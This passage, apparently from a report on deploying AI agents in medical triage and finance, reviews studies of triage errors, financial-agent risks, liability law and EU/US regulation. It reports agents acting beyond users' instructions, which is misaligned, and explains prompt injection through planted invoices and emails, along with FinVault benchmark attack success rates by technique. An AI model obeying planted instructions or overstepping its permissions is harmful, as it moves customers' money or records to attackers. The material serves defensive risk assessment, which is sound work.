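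The asthma patient without measurements is harder to judge. The test kept the emergency label for this case after removing the measurements that helped justify it. Nearly every model rated the case below an emergency in every format, and a doctor who audited the replication disagreed that it had to be an emergency.

The original study still shows a serious failure on one asthma patient, frequent over-triage of mild cases and unreliable crisis notices, all in a January 2026 product. The 52% should not serve as a general rate for missed emergencies. The replication shows that the format can change the measured rate a lot, which matters when choosing between strict and lenient scoring, but it doesn't show that any of these models gives safe advice.

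OpenAI's point about updates is also reasonable, since new versions can perform very differently. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, which used 37 real emergency-department cases, doctors judged the triage unsafe in 41% of cases for ChatGPT 3.5 and 22% for ChatGPT 4.0. Much newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 responses, 4 under-triaged ones are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

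### How the errors arise

A model can have the relevant information and still choose the wrong triage level. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same vignettes. A simple classifier could tell from that activity, almost perfectly, whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, both when the prompt demanded a letter and when it allowed free text. The signal was weaker just before the model chose its letter. This fits the asthma explanations that mentioned danger signs but advised waiting, although nobody has made the same measurements inside ChatGPT Health.

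Conversation adds another problem, which Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They gave six models conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, one piece at a time. The models rated urgency on a five-level hospital scale after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points. Most of the conversations were simulated from hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

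The ratings barely improved as the conversation went on. Deleting later exchanges changed almost nothing, but deleting the opening complaint shifted the ratings at every point that followed. If a patient begins with "I have a headache" and mentions four replies later that her speech was slurred that morning, a nurse would treat the slurred speech as a new and more urgent problem. A model that behaves like the ones in this study may keep rating her case as a headache.

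Every model under-triaged the most urgent patients at every point in the conversation. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct rating fell as the model saw more of the conversation. Overlooking the later turns does not fully explain these errors, because two of the models could list the warning signs when asked.

In a further test on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three clinicians decided when they had heard enough. The clinicians tended to wait longer. Their agreement with the correct ratings was between 0.89 and 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, while the best model reached 0.295. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to get the rating right. The same models had scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete written records, so a clinic that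 tests an agent only on finished records may greatly overestimate how well it will do in a live conversation.

A second model may not catch these errors, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct ratings. Asking a model to check its own work may not help much either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compared ten models and found that models that judged their own output more consistently also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

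Conditional advice creates a different risk. In the replication, about 60% of the patient-style free-text answers made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have. For the diabetic patient without measurements, typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to take. That is sensible advice for someone who reads and follows all of it, but the condition is lost in a clinic whose scheduling tool accepts only one of four urgency levels. The nurse sees "within 24 to 48 hours", and nobody checks whether the patient took the reading.

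Patients may not mention some of the most important facts because they don't see the connection to their symptoms, so the agent has to ask about them or find them in the record. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) gives examples of mild complaints that become urgent given the patient's history. A slight headache with dizziness is more alarming in a man who had a brief stroke-like attack six months ago, and minor bruising matters more in a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting.

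### An agent that orders a queue

Gupta and colleagues also simulated what happens when an agent's ratings control a queue. They modelled a six-hour session at a district hospital in Jabalpur, India, with six doctors and 368 invented patients, and repeated it 30 times. They compared seeing patients in order of arrival, sorting them once with fixed rules, and using an agent that could raise a patient's urgency because of their medical history or because their condition got worse in the queue. These are the average waits in minutes:

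| Urgency | Order of arrival | Fixed rules | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 36 | 1 | 8 |
| High | 32 | 1 | 52 |
| Medium | 33 | 9 | 102 |
| Low | 34 | 86 | 142 |

The agent got 94% of critical patients to a doctor within ten minutes, compared with 31% when patients were seen in order of arrival and 100% under fixed rules. But it raised so many patients to high urgency that the rating meant little. The high-urgency group grew from 36 people to about 178, while the hospital still saw about 40 patients an hour. Over-triage like this does harm because moving one patient forward makes others wait longer. Switching off both of the agent's reasons for raising patients cut the average wait for everyone from 77 minutes to 28.

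The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the rules' perfect score covers only the 13 patients they counted as critical. The agent counted about 25, and the rules could have left the other 12 or so waiting much longer without affecting their score. But the researchers designed the patients with medical records to look less ill than they were, and chose the random rates at which patients deteriorated. The simulation shows what could happen if many patients carry hidden risks, but not how many real patients do or how well an agent would identify them.

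Gupta and colleagues used a model of the agent's behaviour for the 30 repetitions, and also ran all 368 patients through a real language model once. Of the 248 patients without medical records, the language model rated 61 (24.6%) as less urgent than the dataset did. The researchers call these misses "clinically defensible" because most were routine complaints rated low instead of medium urgency, but they describe no review by a clinician, so this is their own judgement. The lower rating would also mean a longer wait, because low-urgency patients in their agent's queue waited 40 minutes longer on average than medium-urgency ones.

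The paper contradicts itself about the critical patients. It states that the model under-triaged no critical patient without a medical record, but then describes an under-triaged critical patient whom its results list as having no record. That patient had white discharge with itching and burning, which usually points to a common infection, so the "critical" label may itself be the mistake. One miss among 13 critical patients is also too few to estimate the miss rate, which could be below 1% or above 30%. The misses may well be defensible, but a doctor would have to check both the labels and the model's answers to establish that.

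### How nurses and the public do

Human triage is also often wrong. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax et al., 2023) compared triage ratings with the care patients later received in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. By that standard, staff rated urgency too low in 3.3% of visits and too high in 28.9%.

The 3.3% has the same weakness as the overall accuracy figure in example A, because most visits are not emergencies. Of the patients who turned out to need stabilising treatment, staff had placed only about two-thirds in the two most urgent levels. An agent that missed a third of emergencies might be no worse than the staff, even though that rate would sound unacceptable.

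The figures for nurses and chatbots are still not directly comparable. Sax and colleagues judged each rating by what happened later, which the nurse could not have known, while the ChatGPT Health test used cases whose answers doctors had agreed on in advance. The consequences also differ, because a patient whom a hospital nurse rates too low is already in the hospital, where someone may notice if she collapses, while a patient whom an app rates too low may be alone at home. A clinic therefore needs figures for its own nurses on the same kind of messages that its agent would handle.

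Even a correct model may not lead to a correct decision. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to handle invented medical scenarios with either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 45% of the time, no better than people without them.

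The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between model and user may persist, however. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A model that answers vignettes better doesn't automatically fix either problem, though one that asks better questions might.

### Whether an agent has injured anyone

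None of these studies attributes an injury to an AI agent, and none could have. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal that they had no data on real use, Srirag and colleagues used conversations written by models or clinicians, and Gupta and colleagues invented their patients. The studies measure how often an output is wrong but not how often a wrong output leads to serious harm, so the 10% in example A has to be an assumption.

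A lack of reported injuries would be weak evidence that triage agents are safe, because a death that follows a wrong rating may not be traced to it. If a man dies at home after an app advises him to wait, his death certificate will list asthma or a stroke, and his family may not know that he asked an app. If a clinic's agent put him low in a queue, he may never have known it himself. An inquest, a safety investigation or a lawsuit could connect the death to the rating, but investigators would need the conversation, the rating and the time at which anyone acted on it.

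## How agents with access to financial records cause loss

A wrong triage label harms a patient mainly by making them wait. An agent that works with financial records can do harm in more ways. It can misread a record, show it to the wrong party, take an action nobody asked for, or obey instructions that an outsider planted in something it reads.

### Misreading a record

A bank record usually gives only a date, an amount and a short description, which may be an abbreviation of the payee's name. The agent has to guess the rest, so it may, for example, mistake a refund for income.

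A customer who gets the agent's advice can often catch such a mistake, but when the agent advises a lender, the applicant may never see how it read her records. Suppose a freelance translator's clients pay her through a payment app, and she moves the money to her bank once a month. The lender's agent mistakes some of those deposits for transfers between her own accounts and concludes that she earns half her actual income. The lender then offers her a $20,000 loan at 13% instead of 9%. She pays about $40 a month more for five years, or about $2,400 in total, and the offer may give her no reason to suspect a mistake.

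### Showing records to the wrong party

An agent can leak records without anyone stealing a password. It might attach the wrong statement to an email, paste account details into a web form, or answer one customer's question with another customer's data.

Nobody can recall a leaked record. The company can ask the recipient to delete it, but can't check whether the recipient kept a copy or passed it on. A bank can limit some of the damage by replacing a leaked card number or password, but it can't change a customer's salary, debts or year of payments to a cancer clinic.

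The harm from a leaked financial record depends on who gets it. A fraudster who knows a customer's bank, payday and last three purchases can pose as the bank's security team and persuade her to move her savings. A violent ex-partner might use the same purchases to find out where she now lives. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, but that figure covers all fraud, not just fraud that began with a leaked record.

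### Acting without being asked

An agent with transaction rights can read too much into a vague request, or treat an old permission as a new one. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* favors an assistant that asks for permission every time, so that it can't take a remark from last Tuesday as permission for a transfer today.

An agent with broader standing permissions has more room to make this kind of mistake. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from agents that only advise to agents that manage a whole portfolio. A delegated agent, one level below full autonomy, makes a broad range of transactions under set policies, and people review them only periodically. A mistaken payment may go unnoticed until that review, which means about two weeks on average if reviews are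 monthly. A payment to the wrong person can also harm people other than the customer, such as a landlord or employee who goes unpaid.

### Obeying planted instructions

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from others in that text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, an invoice or a web page. If the agent follows them, it may send the attacker money or records while the user believes it is paying bills.

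The bank's checks may not help, because the agent is using the customer's real access and the login, balance and payment limit can all be in order. Mao and colleagues call this a cross-layer attack, in which a failure in one part of the system causes harm in another while bypassing that part's defences. They describe 12 such routes, drawn from research papers, technical documents and incident reports, and mark some as more speculative because few works demonstrate them directly. Their review focuses on blockchains and automated payment systems, so it is less informative about ordinary bank accounts.

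An attacker who plants instructions can cause a misreading, a leak or an unwanted payment, and can choose the target. When an agent makes a payment by accident, the money may go to the customer's electricity company or her sister, who will probably return it. An attacker has the money sent to himself, prefers payments that nobody can reverse and, if the method works, uses it on the next customer. A company should therefore expect to recover a smaller share of money lost to attacks than of money lost to accidents.

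### FinVault

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often attackers could get financial agents to break the rules. The researchers built 31 simulated workplaces for tasks such as approving loans, reviewing insurance claims and checking payments abroad. They based these on real regulatory cases. Each workplace had a database the agent could change, rules it had to follow and a log of its actions. Each also had three to five weaknesses, 107 in total, such as a way to get a fraudulent approval or extract customer data.

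The researchers then attacked each weakness with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. Financial compliance and security specialists wrote the first versions, language models produced variations, and security experts checked the results. The researchers also tested safety filters, using 107 harmless requests to count false alarms.

An attack counted as successful only if it triggered one of the weaknesses. The researchers checked this using the agent's tool calls, the resulting changes and the conversation, so an agent that wrote "I can't approve this" but approved the loan anyway would not pass as safe. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the 107 weaknesses that at least one of the eight techniques could exploit.

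| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 7.4% | 21% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6.7% | 26% |

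The second column of figures matters more to a bank, because an attacker who fails once can usually try again. Which model is safest also depends on the measure. Claude-Haiku-4.5 resisted slightly more attacks than Claude-Sonnet-4.5, but attackers exploited 28 of its weaknesses and only 22 of Sonnet's.

Haiku's failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. If each of the eight techniques had an independent 6.7% chance of exploiting each weakness, attackers would have exploited about 43% of the weaknesses at least once, but they exploited only 26%. A deployer may therefore be able to find the tasks on which an agent keeps failing and withhold them from it.

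Attacks that gave the agent a role to play succeeded 33% of the time on average across the ten models, compared with 21% for attacks that disguised their text with an encoding. On Haiku, however, encoded attacks succeeded slightly more often than role-play attacks.

Yang and colleagues also report that insurance tasks were the easiest to attack and lending tasks were among the harder ones. They suggest this is because lending has firmer rules, but that explanation is doubtful because their "credit and lending" scenarios also include reviewing insurance claims and giving investment advice.

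The success rates don't predict how often customers will lose money. The paper's attacks arrive as requests to the agent, which is more like a fraudster talking to a bank's own agent than a customer's assistant reading a dishonest invoice. The scoring also gives a small breach the same weight as a ruinous one. All ten models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The large differences between models on the same attacks are more informative than any single success rate, and show that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

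### Which payments can come back

Whether a customer recovers a mistaken or fraudulent payment depends partly on how the agent sent it.

| Payment | How the money can come back |
|---|---|
| Card purchase | The card issuer can dispute it and recover the money from the merchant's bank, usually within a few months |
| US bank debit through the ACH network | The customer's bank can return an unauthorised debit for about 60 days, and the sender can reverse a few kinds of error, such as a duplicate, within five banking days |
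| Wire transfer | Once the receiving bank has accepted the payment, it has to agree to any cancellation |
| Instant bank payment | The payment is final within seconds, so the sender's bank can only ask for the money back |
| Cryptocurrency | In most cases only the recipient can send it back |

The difference is largely deliberate. Card networks have rules for disputes because buyers want protection from dishonest sellers. Wires and instant payments are final because recipients want to know that the money is theirs, for instance before they hand over the keys to a house.

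A customer can lose money on a mistaken trade even if she reverses it. If an agent sells 100 shares at $50 by mistake and the price rises to $54 before she notices, buying them back costs her $400 more than she received. She may also owe tax on the sale.

In example B, the invented app with 100,000 linked accounts, the agent made $400,000 of mistaken transfers a month and the company recovered 70%, leaving a loss of $120,000. The payment method can change that loss even if the agent's error rate stays the same. If the company recovered 90% of mistaken transfers sent as ordinary debits and 30% of those sent as instant payments, it would lose $160,000 a month with the money split equally between the two methods, and $280,000 with all of it sent by instant payment.

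### What banks found in October 2026

Several large US banks announced limits on outside agents in October. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in just any outside agent, because of the risk to clients and the bank. Business Today quotes him as warning that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". The next day, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank wanted a person to authorise any money leaving an account.

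Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Customers can still give read-only access to some account data through certain approved companies. Charles Schwab was also turning away agents, including Muse, a personal assistant Meta launched in September.

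On 22 October, Mills reported that banks were finding unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords, which breaks most banks' rules. The same day, Reuters confirmed through two people familiar with the situation that major banks were blocking outside agents.

Mills attributes the more alarming claims to unnamed sources, who told her that some agents had contacted banks' call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. She names no customer and describes none of these actions in detail.

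Mills's sources also said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did, so they may struggle to judge whether it went beyond its instructions. A bank sees the login, the clicks and the payments, but not the customer's conversation with the agent. An agent that rang a call centre to dispute a charge might have been doing what its user wanted.

Mills's sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson told her that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts can be true if the block was a precaution. The bank does not object to agents in general, since in June it had disclosed plans to open its systems for managing employee stock plans to agents built by its corporate clients, according to InvestmentNews.

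Gulf News points out that neither Mills nor Reuters reported a confirmed loss to a customer, and IBTimes UK adds that Mills did not say how many accounts were affected. The only count comes from Schwab. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that it blocked major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is very few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, but it includes only the agents that Schwab recognised.

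These reports show that customers were sharing passwords with agents and that banks had started to block the agents, but not that any agent stole or lost money. The banks still planned how they would secure accounts quickly and restore customers' access after an incident.

### The case against blocking

Customers have a strong claim to use their own financial data as they like. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their account information in electronic form, and the Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent acting for one. Congress presumably had people and companies in mind, so it is debatable whether the definition covers software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a detailed rule on this right in 2024 and reopened it the following year. OvationCXM, a software vendor, describes a bill, the AI AGENT Act of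 2026, that would define an AI system authorised to act as a user's digital representative.

A right to information is a good reason to let an agent read an account, but a weaker reason to let it move money. Most of the banks' restrictions are consistent with that distinction because they allow approved read-only connections. But banks still influence which companies get approved, and the TechRadar columnist, though worried about agents, dislikes the idea of banks deciding which services their customers may use. Blocking agents can also hurt the people who most need their help, such as customers who can't easily use the bank's website because of a disability.

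Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. According to The Paypers, Apollo's chief economist warned that agents could automatically move households' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits. A year earlier, McKinsey had estimated that such changes could cost banks up to $170 billion if they failed to adapt (Bloomberg, *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit*, 2025).

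At the same rates, a customer with $10,000 in an average checking account misses out on $320 to $490 a year. An agent with read-only access could point this out, and she could move the money herself. Many people would never get round to it, so an agent that moves the money for them is attractive to customers and threatening to banks. JPMorgan is building its own tool for idle cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

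Banks benefit from cheap deposits, which is a reason to examine their safety arguments closely but doesn't make those arguments wrong. An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, so refusing shared passwords is sensible even when it also protects a bank's profits. The tools a bank approves instead are better evidence of its motives. If they can move idle cash only into the bank's own products, customers have reason to suspect that safety isn't its only reason for blocking shared passwords.

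### Who bears the loss

When an agent sends money to the wrong place and it can't be recovered, someone bears the loss. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says a refund is highly unlikely, citing the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act. That is roughly right for refunds from the bank when the agent uses a password the customer gave it, but it is too broad as a general rule.

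The Act limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A customer whose card or code is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she does not report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

These limits apply only to an unauthorised transfer, which the Act defines as one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave their card, code or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, applies this exclusion to a relative or colleague who exceeds their authority. If a woman gives her brother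 her card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the whole loss.

An agent's operator resembles a brother whom a customer has given access to her account. If the law treats them alike, a customer who shares her password with an agent has no claim on her bank under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act when the agent sends $400 to the wrong payee. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the Act's limits on liability may not apply when agents are involved.

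There are several situations in which the customer's position is better than Engadget suggests:

- **She has told the bank to stop.** Once she has notified it that the agent may no longer make transfers, any later ones count as unauthorised. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not be enough, because the bank may never hear of it.
- **A thief steals the password from the agent's operator.** She didn't give the thief access, so the normal limits should apply if he logs in himself. Under Regulation E, her carelessness with the password doesn't raise her share of the loss.
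- **The operator is at fault.** The Act's limits concern her bank, and she may have a separate claim against the company behind the agent. An opinion piece, American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, suggests that liability could shift to that company if its agent acts improperly.

Transfers caused by planted instructions are harder to classify under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The thief never had the customer's password, but he got the agent to use it for him. The bank could argue that the transfer came from a party the customer had given access to, and the customer could argue that a thief started it. The wording of the Act, which dates from 1978, doesn't settle the question.

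Contracts will decide some of these disputes. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are rewriting their terms to clarify liability, according to Business Today, but a bank's terms cannot waive the rights the Act gives customers. Companies that offer agents can also write terms. Robinhood, a US broker, offers accounts for agents with separate funds, limits on what the agents can do and an emergency stop, but American Banker notes that the customer carries the risk.

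Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent with her security details. The EU's equivalent directive is similar, but the limit is €50. A customer whose agent goes beyond her instructions can therefore argue that she never consented to the payment. The bank can reply that she consented by letting the agent use her login, or that sharing it was gross negligence, and the outcome would depend on the facts.

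If a customer uses a regulated company that starts payments on her behalf, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment first and then recover the money from that company if it was responsible. The customer doesn't have to work out whose software failed. She doesn't get this protection if she uses an unregulated agent that logs in with her password.

The US position also conflicts with what many people consider fair. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, in which 39% of respondents thought the AI company should be liable when an agent's purchase or account action goes wrong. Only 20% thought the customer should be liable, and 11% chose the bank or payment processor.

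### "Cut my monthly costs"

Suppose a customer tells her agent, "Cut my monthly costs." Her records include payments of $18 for a streaming service, $45 for a gym and $30 to "HLM Direct", her home insurer. The payment description doesn't mention insurance, and the agent finds no sign in her records that she has used the service in three years, so it concludes that HLM Direct is a forgotten subscription.

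With read-only access, the agent can only recommend that she cancel all three to save $93 a month. If she contacts HLM Direct to cancel, she will probably realise that it is her insurer. Some risk remains, because she might trust the agent and stop the payment in her bank's app instead.

If the agent has transaction rights, it stops the payment itself. The insurer then emails her a warning that her cover will end unless she pays within 30 days. If the agent also manages her email, it may file the warning as a routine message from a company she has left. Her next bank statement shows lower spending, which is what she asked for, so nothing prompts her to look more closely.

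For the first 30 days, she can fix the mistake by paying the missed $30, and she keeps her cover. In the seventh week, a pipe bursts and causes $12,000 of damage. The insurer may agree to start a new policy, but it won't cover a pipe that burst while she was uninsured. If the agent had cancelled her life insurance instead, she might not be able to get a new policy at all if she had become ill since taking out the old one.

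Now suppose the same mistake affects 1,000 customers, and 2% of those who lose their cover each suffer $12,000 of damage before they notice. If the agent only gives advice and 10% of customers follow it without checking, 100 lose their cover and two suffer the damage, for a total of $24,000. If the agent acts by itself, all 1,000 lose their cover and 20 suffer the damage, for a total of $240,000. In this example, which uses invented numbers, read-only access reduces losses only to the extent that customers check the advice.

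The limits in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would not help any of the 20, because no money left their accounts without permission. The British and European refund rules wouldn't help either, because they deal with payments that were made, and these losses came from a payment that the agent stopped. Each customer would have to claim against the company that provides the agent, whose terms may limit what it owes. The company could also point out that a customer had asked for lower costs and got them, and she would have to show that no reasonable reading of her request included dropping her home insurance.

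## Deciding which uses are high-stakes

A company could easily have seen the agent that stopped the home-insurance payment as a harmless money-saving tool and approved it. The danger came from which payments the agent could stop and how many weeks passed before anyone checked, and neither appears in a product description. A deployer therefore has to trace the effects of each agent's output before deciding how much testing and review the agent needs.

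### A screening procedure

Someone who does the work, such as a triage nurse or a payments clerk, should answer these questions for each use, together with someone who knows what the software can do:

1. What happens after the output if nobody intervenes?
2. What is the worst credible outcome for one person?
3. What is the worst credible outcome for all users at once?
4. Can anyone undo the effect, and until when?
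5. Who would notice a failure, and how soon?
6. Does a law or a supplier's contract put this use in a special category?

The first answer should be a chain of events with times. For example, the agent writes "within 24 to 48 hours" at 5pm, the scheduling tool puts the patient's message near the bottom of the list, the clinic closes at 6pm, and a nurse opens the message at 11 the next morning. The times show that the patient might wait 18 hours, which a vague answer such as "the agent sorts messages" would leave out.

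Like IMDRF's risk categories, the chain should leave out any check the deployer plans to add, because nobody knows how many errors a check will catch until someone tests it.

An outcome is credible if a few ordinary events could produce it. For the second question, the deployer should think of the most vulnerable person likely to use the service, such as a patient alone at home or a customer whose rent is due tomorrow. For the third, the deployer can suppose that one bad instruction affects every case for a day, or that every record the agent can read is leaked.

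The fourth and fifth answers only make sense together. The customer whose insurance lapsed found out too late to restore her cover, so it didn't help her that the mistake had once been reversible. If only the customer could notice a failure, the deployer should ask what she would see if one occurred.

The deployer should repeat the screening when the agent gains a tool, a data source or a new group of users. With a payment tool, the agent can make a wrong transfer rather than just give wrong advice, and access to email lets outsiders send the agent instructions. A triage app for adults becomes more dangerous when parents start using it for babies, who can get worse within hours and can't describe their symptoms. A new model version mainly calls for new tests, because it changes the agent's failure rate more than it changes what a failure can affect.

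### Why one grave answer is enough

A use is high-stakes if it could credibly kill or permanently injure someone, cause a loss the person can't recover from, or seriously harm many people at once. It is also high-stakes if it could do more than minor harm that nobody would notice in time to undo. Minor harm doesn't make a use high-stakes, even if it can't be undone.

Many organisations would instead score each question and average the scores. Suppose a hospital scores two agents this way, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (grave). One agent tells discharged patients how much of each medicine to take, and the other sends marketing emails.

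| Question | Medicine instructions | Marketing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for one person | 5 | 1 |
| Worst outcome for all users at once | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing it | 2 | 5 |
| Difficulty of noticing it | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **2.75** | **3** |

Averaging the scores ranks the emails as the greater risk, although a wrong dose is the only one of the two errors that can kill someone. In an average, a good score on one question can offset a bad score on another, but being able to phone most patients in time doesn't help the one who has already taken the overdose. Averages are also easy to manipulate. If the hospital added two questions on which the medicine agent scored 1, the agent's average would fall to about 2.2 without patients being any safer.

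To decide which high-stakes use to deal with first, the deployer still needs an estimate of each use's expected harm, like the one for example A, because one grave answer isn't enough to rank them.

### What EU law lists

Annex III of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists high-risk uses. The most relevant here are AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, unless it is used to detect financial fraud, and AI for emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and emergency patient triage. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system, but deployers also have some, including human oversight.

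These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

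The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how the Commission reads the list. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026. The draft contains dozens of examples, including these:

| Use | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Deciding the order of patients in an emergency department | Yes |
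| Rating the urgency of chats with an emergency mental-health service | Yes |
| Alerting a call-taker that a waiting emergency call may be life-threatening | Yes |
| Scheduling medical appointments | No |
| Scoring a person for a mortgage or a phone contract | Yes |
| Judging a person for a holiday loan | No |
| Detecting forged bank statements | No |

A use stays on the high-risk list even if a human reviews the system's output. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, so the emergency-call system is high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting forms by type, but never for a system that profiles people, for example by using their personal data to assess their health or finances. A company also cannot avoid high-risk status by dividing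 triage among three agents, one to ask the questions, one to score the answers and one to book the appointment, because the Commission would assess them as one system.

An agent in an emergency department is clearly on the list. The agent in example A is harder to place, because it works for an ordinary clinic and only 30 of its 1,000 daily contacts are emergencies. Medical-device law may cover it instead. The AI Act treats software that is itself a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A clinic that adapts a general chatbot for triage may also have to take on the provider's duties, because the Act assigns them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

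The list matches the real stakes much less well for financial uses. It includes a credit check for a phone contract of €20 a month, but not reading someone's bank records or moving their savings. The rules for regulated products don't fill this gap, because the European Commission excludes "purely financial loss" from the dangers that make software a safety component. The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it would not include the agent that let a customer's home insurance lapse.

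In example B, the app's agent could therefore lose $120,000 of customers' money every month without counting as high-risk under the Act. Payment and data-protection laws would still apply, but a company that used Annex III as its only screening test would miss the problem.

### What US rules cover

The US has no general list of high-risk uses for private companies. For triage, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards the software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets an exemption that Congress created in 2016. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the exemption covers software that supports health professionals, but only if they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

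An app that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption. CITI Program, which provides research-ethics training, calls decision support for patients "generally device territory" in a summary. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new guidance doesn't cover consumer-facing tools. The software's intended use also matters, so a general chatbot may not be regulated as a device if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even though millions of people ask it about symptoms.

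Urgency can also rule out the exemption, because a professional who has to act quickly may be unable to review the software's reasons. The 2026 guidance moved this point from one criterion to another, but Covington concludes that the FDA's approach hasn't changed and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". This is a problem for clinic triage, where the agent has to tell strokes from sore throats, so its developer can't promise that it will be used only for decisions that can wait.

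Federal agencies have a broader test for the AI they use themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. These rules apply to government hospitals for veterans but not to private clinics. A private clinic could still use the test, which depends on how people use an output and works equally well for a label, a score or a summary.

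Some states regulate important decisions by private companies. By January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about matters such as lending and healthcare to notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties don't apply if the decision is really made by a person who understands the output and has the authority to change it, so a human reviewer can exempt a use in California, unlike in the EU. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that clinics and banks hold under other privacy laws.

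Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on "consequential decisions" in areas including healthcare and lending. The state then delayed the law until June 2026 to give legislators time to reconsider it, so deployers there have to check which version applies.

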